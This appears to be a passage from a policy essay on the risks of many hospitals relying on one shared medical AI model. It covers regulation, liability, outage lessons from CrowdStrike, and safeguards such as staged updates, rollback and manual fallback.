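Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework*, note that the United States divides oversight between device regulation and the certification of health software, with no single law covering both. The European Union has rules for medical devices and a general AI law, the AI Act, which treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Under Article 26, hospitals using high-risk systems must appoint competent people to oversee them, keep automatic logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the supplier and the authorities. These duties will not apply to medical devices before August 2027. Six months of logs would be far too little to investigate a fault like the one in QRISK2, parts of which went back seven years.

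The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also add a model because of its reach, for example if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

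The measure of reach comes closest of these rules to counting the sites that share a model. But it counts businesses in every industry, so it would not show that most hospitals in one country depended on the same model. It could also miss hospitals that buy a product built on the model, because they may be registered only with the product's supplier.

The World Health Organization can advise governments but cannot regulate products. Its 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, which process several kinds of data such as text and images, recommends mandatory independent audits after a model's release if it is used on a large scale. To find out how many medical products depended on the model, an auditor would need a list of the products built on it as well as the model itself.

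### Who pays for the harm

If a shared model harms patients at many hospitals, the law has to decide who compensates them. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that more capable AI is making it less clear what counts as negligence. The American Medical Association, which represents US doctors, has called for clear accountability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the association's issue brief gives doctors, AI developers and health-care organisations separate responsibilities. The association argues that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of its development and use is outside their control.

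The brief also targets indemnification clauses in suppliers' contracts, as Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such clauses can make the customer pay the supplier's legal costs and damages. The supplier of a shared model could use them to pass the cost of one mistake to hundreds of hospitals, none of which could have corrected the model.

On 9 November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that liability for a defective product should rest with its vendor, manufacturer or distributor, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants legal protection for doctors who reject an AI recommendation. Both proposals would benefit doctors, but the second could also help contain a shared error, because a doctor who fears being sued for rejecting the model's advice is more likely to repeat its mistake.

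These proposals leave it unclear how much responsibility the base model's developer bears. The developer may be the only company able to repair the fault, but it may have sold nothing to the hospital. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* describes a separate, non-binding AMA framework for AI that carries out clinical tasks. It would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. On that principle, the base model's developer should bear at least part of the responsibility.

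Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, write that new laws will hold California hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care. This gives hospitals a strong reason to test their tools, although they cannot inspect a base model that the supplier keeps secret.

A shared fault could also produce more claims than one supplier can pay. In the epidemic example, a faulty system gave 120,000 people the wrong diagnosis. If 1% of them won $200,000 each, the total would be $240 million. A small supplier might go bankrupt, leaving patients without compensation and hospitals without anyone to repair the model.

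### When a shared system disappears

ECRI ranks being unprepared for "digital darkness", a sudden loss of electronic systems, as the second most serious health technology hazard of 2026, after the misuse of chatbots. CrowdStrike, a security company, caused such a loss on 19 July 2024 when it sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not receive a correction over the internet, so staff had to repair them by hand.

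*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* used internet scans to look for unresponsive services at 2,232 US hospitals. It found disruptions at 759 of them, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 were directly involved in patient care, including access to health records and fetal monitoring. Most services returned within six hours. The scans could not measure harm to patients. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected hospitals used its software. Some of the disruptions may therefore have had other causes.

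Hospitals did not lose a diagnostic model that day, but they could lose one in the same way if the supplier's servers failed or a regulator ordered its withdrawal. Suppose a hospital's radiologists read 600 scans a day, taking four minutes each with AI and six without it. Losing the AI would add 20 hours of work a day, or two and a half eight-hour shifts. If only one hospital lost the model, it might borrow staff or send scans elsewhere, but no hospital would have staff to spare if all of them lost it during an epidemic.

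Switching off a faulty model can be worse than continuing to use it. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease that doctors miss in 10% of cases without AI and 5% with it. A fault then makes doctors using the AI miss 35% of cases in one group of 100 patients, while the other 900 are unaffected. Doctors would miss 80 cases in total if they kept using the model and 100 if they switched it off.

| Decision | Missed in the affected group | Missed among other patients | Total |
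|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the model | 35 | 45 | 80 |
| Switch it off for everyone | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Switch it off only for the affected group | 10 | 45 | 55 |

The best choice is to withdraw the model only where it is failing, but this requires knowing which patients are affected. When a fault first appears, a hospital may know only that something is wrong. It then has to weigh the danger of continuing to use a model with an unidentified error against how much work its staff can take on without the model.

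### Safeguards and their costs

Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, told a conference in November 2026 that before hospitals introduce a tool, they should decide who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management explains that someone must be responsible for overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit and deciding when it is safe to restart. Hospitals can practise these steps in drills. An on-call doctor who notices a fault at night should not have to wait for a committee to meet in the morning.

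Failure isolators are barriers that stop one fault from disabling or corrupting other systems. They counter what Macrae calls failure cascades, in which linked failures spread quickly and leave few chances to intervene. CrowdStrike's software ran so deep within Windows that its failure crashed the whole computer. In a hospital, an isolator could be a switch that turns off an AI tool's diagnoses without closing the patient's record. Hospitals could also require a doctor's approval for every drug order, or store AI-written text separately from doctors' notes so that other programs could exclude it after a fault. These measures add software to maintain and steps for staff, which removes some of the convenience the hospital bought the tool for.

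Manual fallback means staff can do the work without AI. They need current paper forms or another way to view results, and enough practice to use them quickly. Regular days without the model would help reveal gaps in the plan, but they would slow the hospital down and deprive some patients of the model's benefits. The colonoscopy studies suggest that such days may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills.

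Staged updates limit how many patients a new fault can reach. If all 100 hospitals in the earlier example install the faulty update together, their pooled results will almost certainly reveal the fault after a month, but by then it will have caused about 100 extra missed diagnoses. If ten hospitals try the update first for two months, there is a 70% chance that their pooled results will reveal the fault after 10 or 20 extra misses. Otherwise the other hospitals install it too, and the total reaches about 120. On average, the staged release reduces the extra misses from about 100 to about 46.

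Delaying a good update can do harm. If the new version would reduce misses from 15% to 10%, making 90 hospitals wait two months would cause about 180 avoidable missed diagnoses. In an epidemic, two months could be most of the wave. A faster method is to run both versions on the same patients, hide the new version's answers from the staff treating them, and have other doctors review the cases where the two versions disagree. This needs more computing power and takes up doctors' time, which is scarce in an emergency. It also cannot reveal a mistake that both versions make.

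Rollback is quick only if the supplier still has the old version ready to run. Keeping it available costs money, and hospitals may also have to undo changes made to other software so that it would work with the new version. Rollback may bring back faults that the update corrected. If the update enabled the model to recognise a new disease, rollback would remove that ability.

A second system with a different base model can take over when the first fails, although the two may still share some errors. The hospital has to pay for both, test both and train staff to use both. The backup also needs its own connection to the patient's data, in case the main system's connection is at fault. Using the backup on a small share of patients every day would keep staff familiar with it, and disagreements between the two systems might reveal a fault in the main one. But both models may misread a new disease,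 so the hospital would still need doctors and laboratory tests that do not depend on either.
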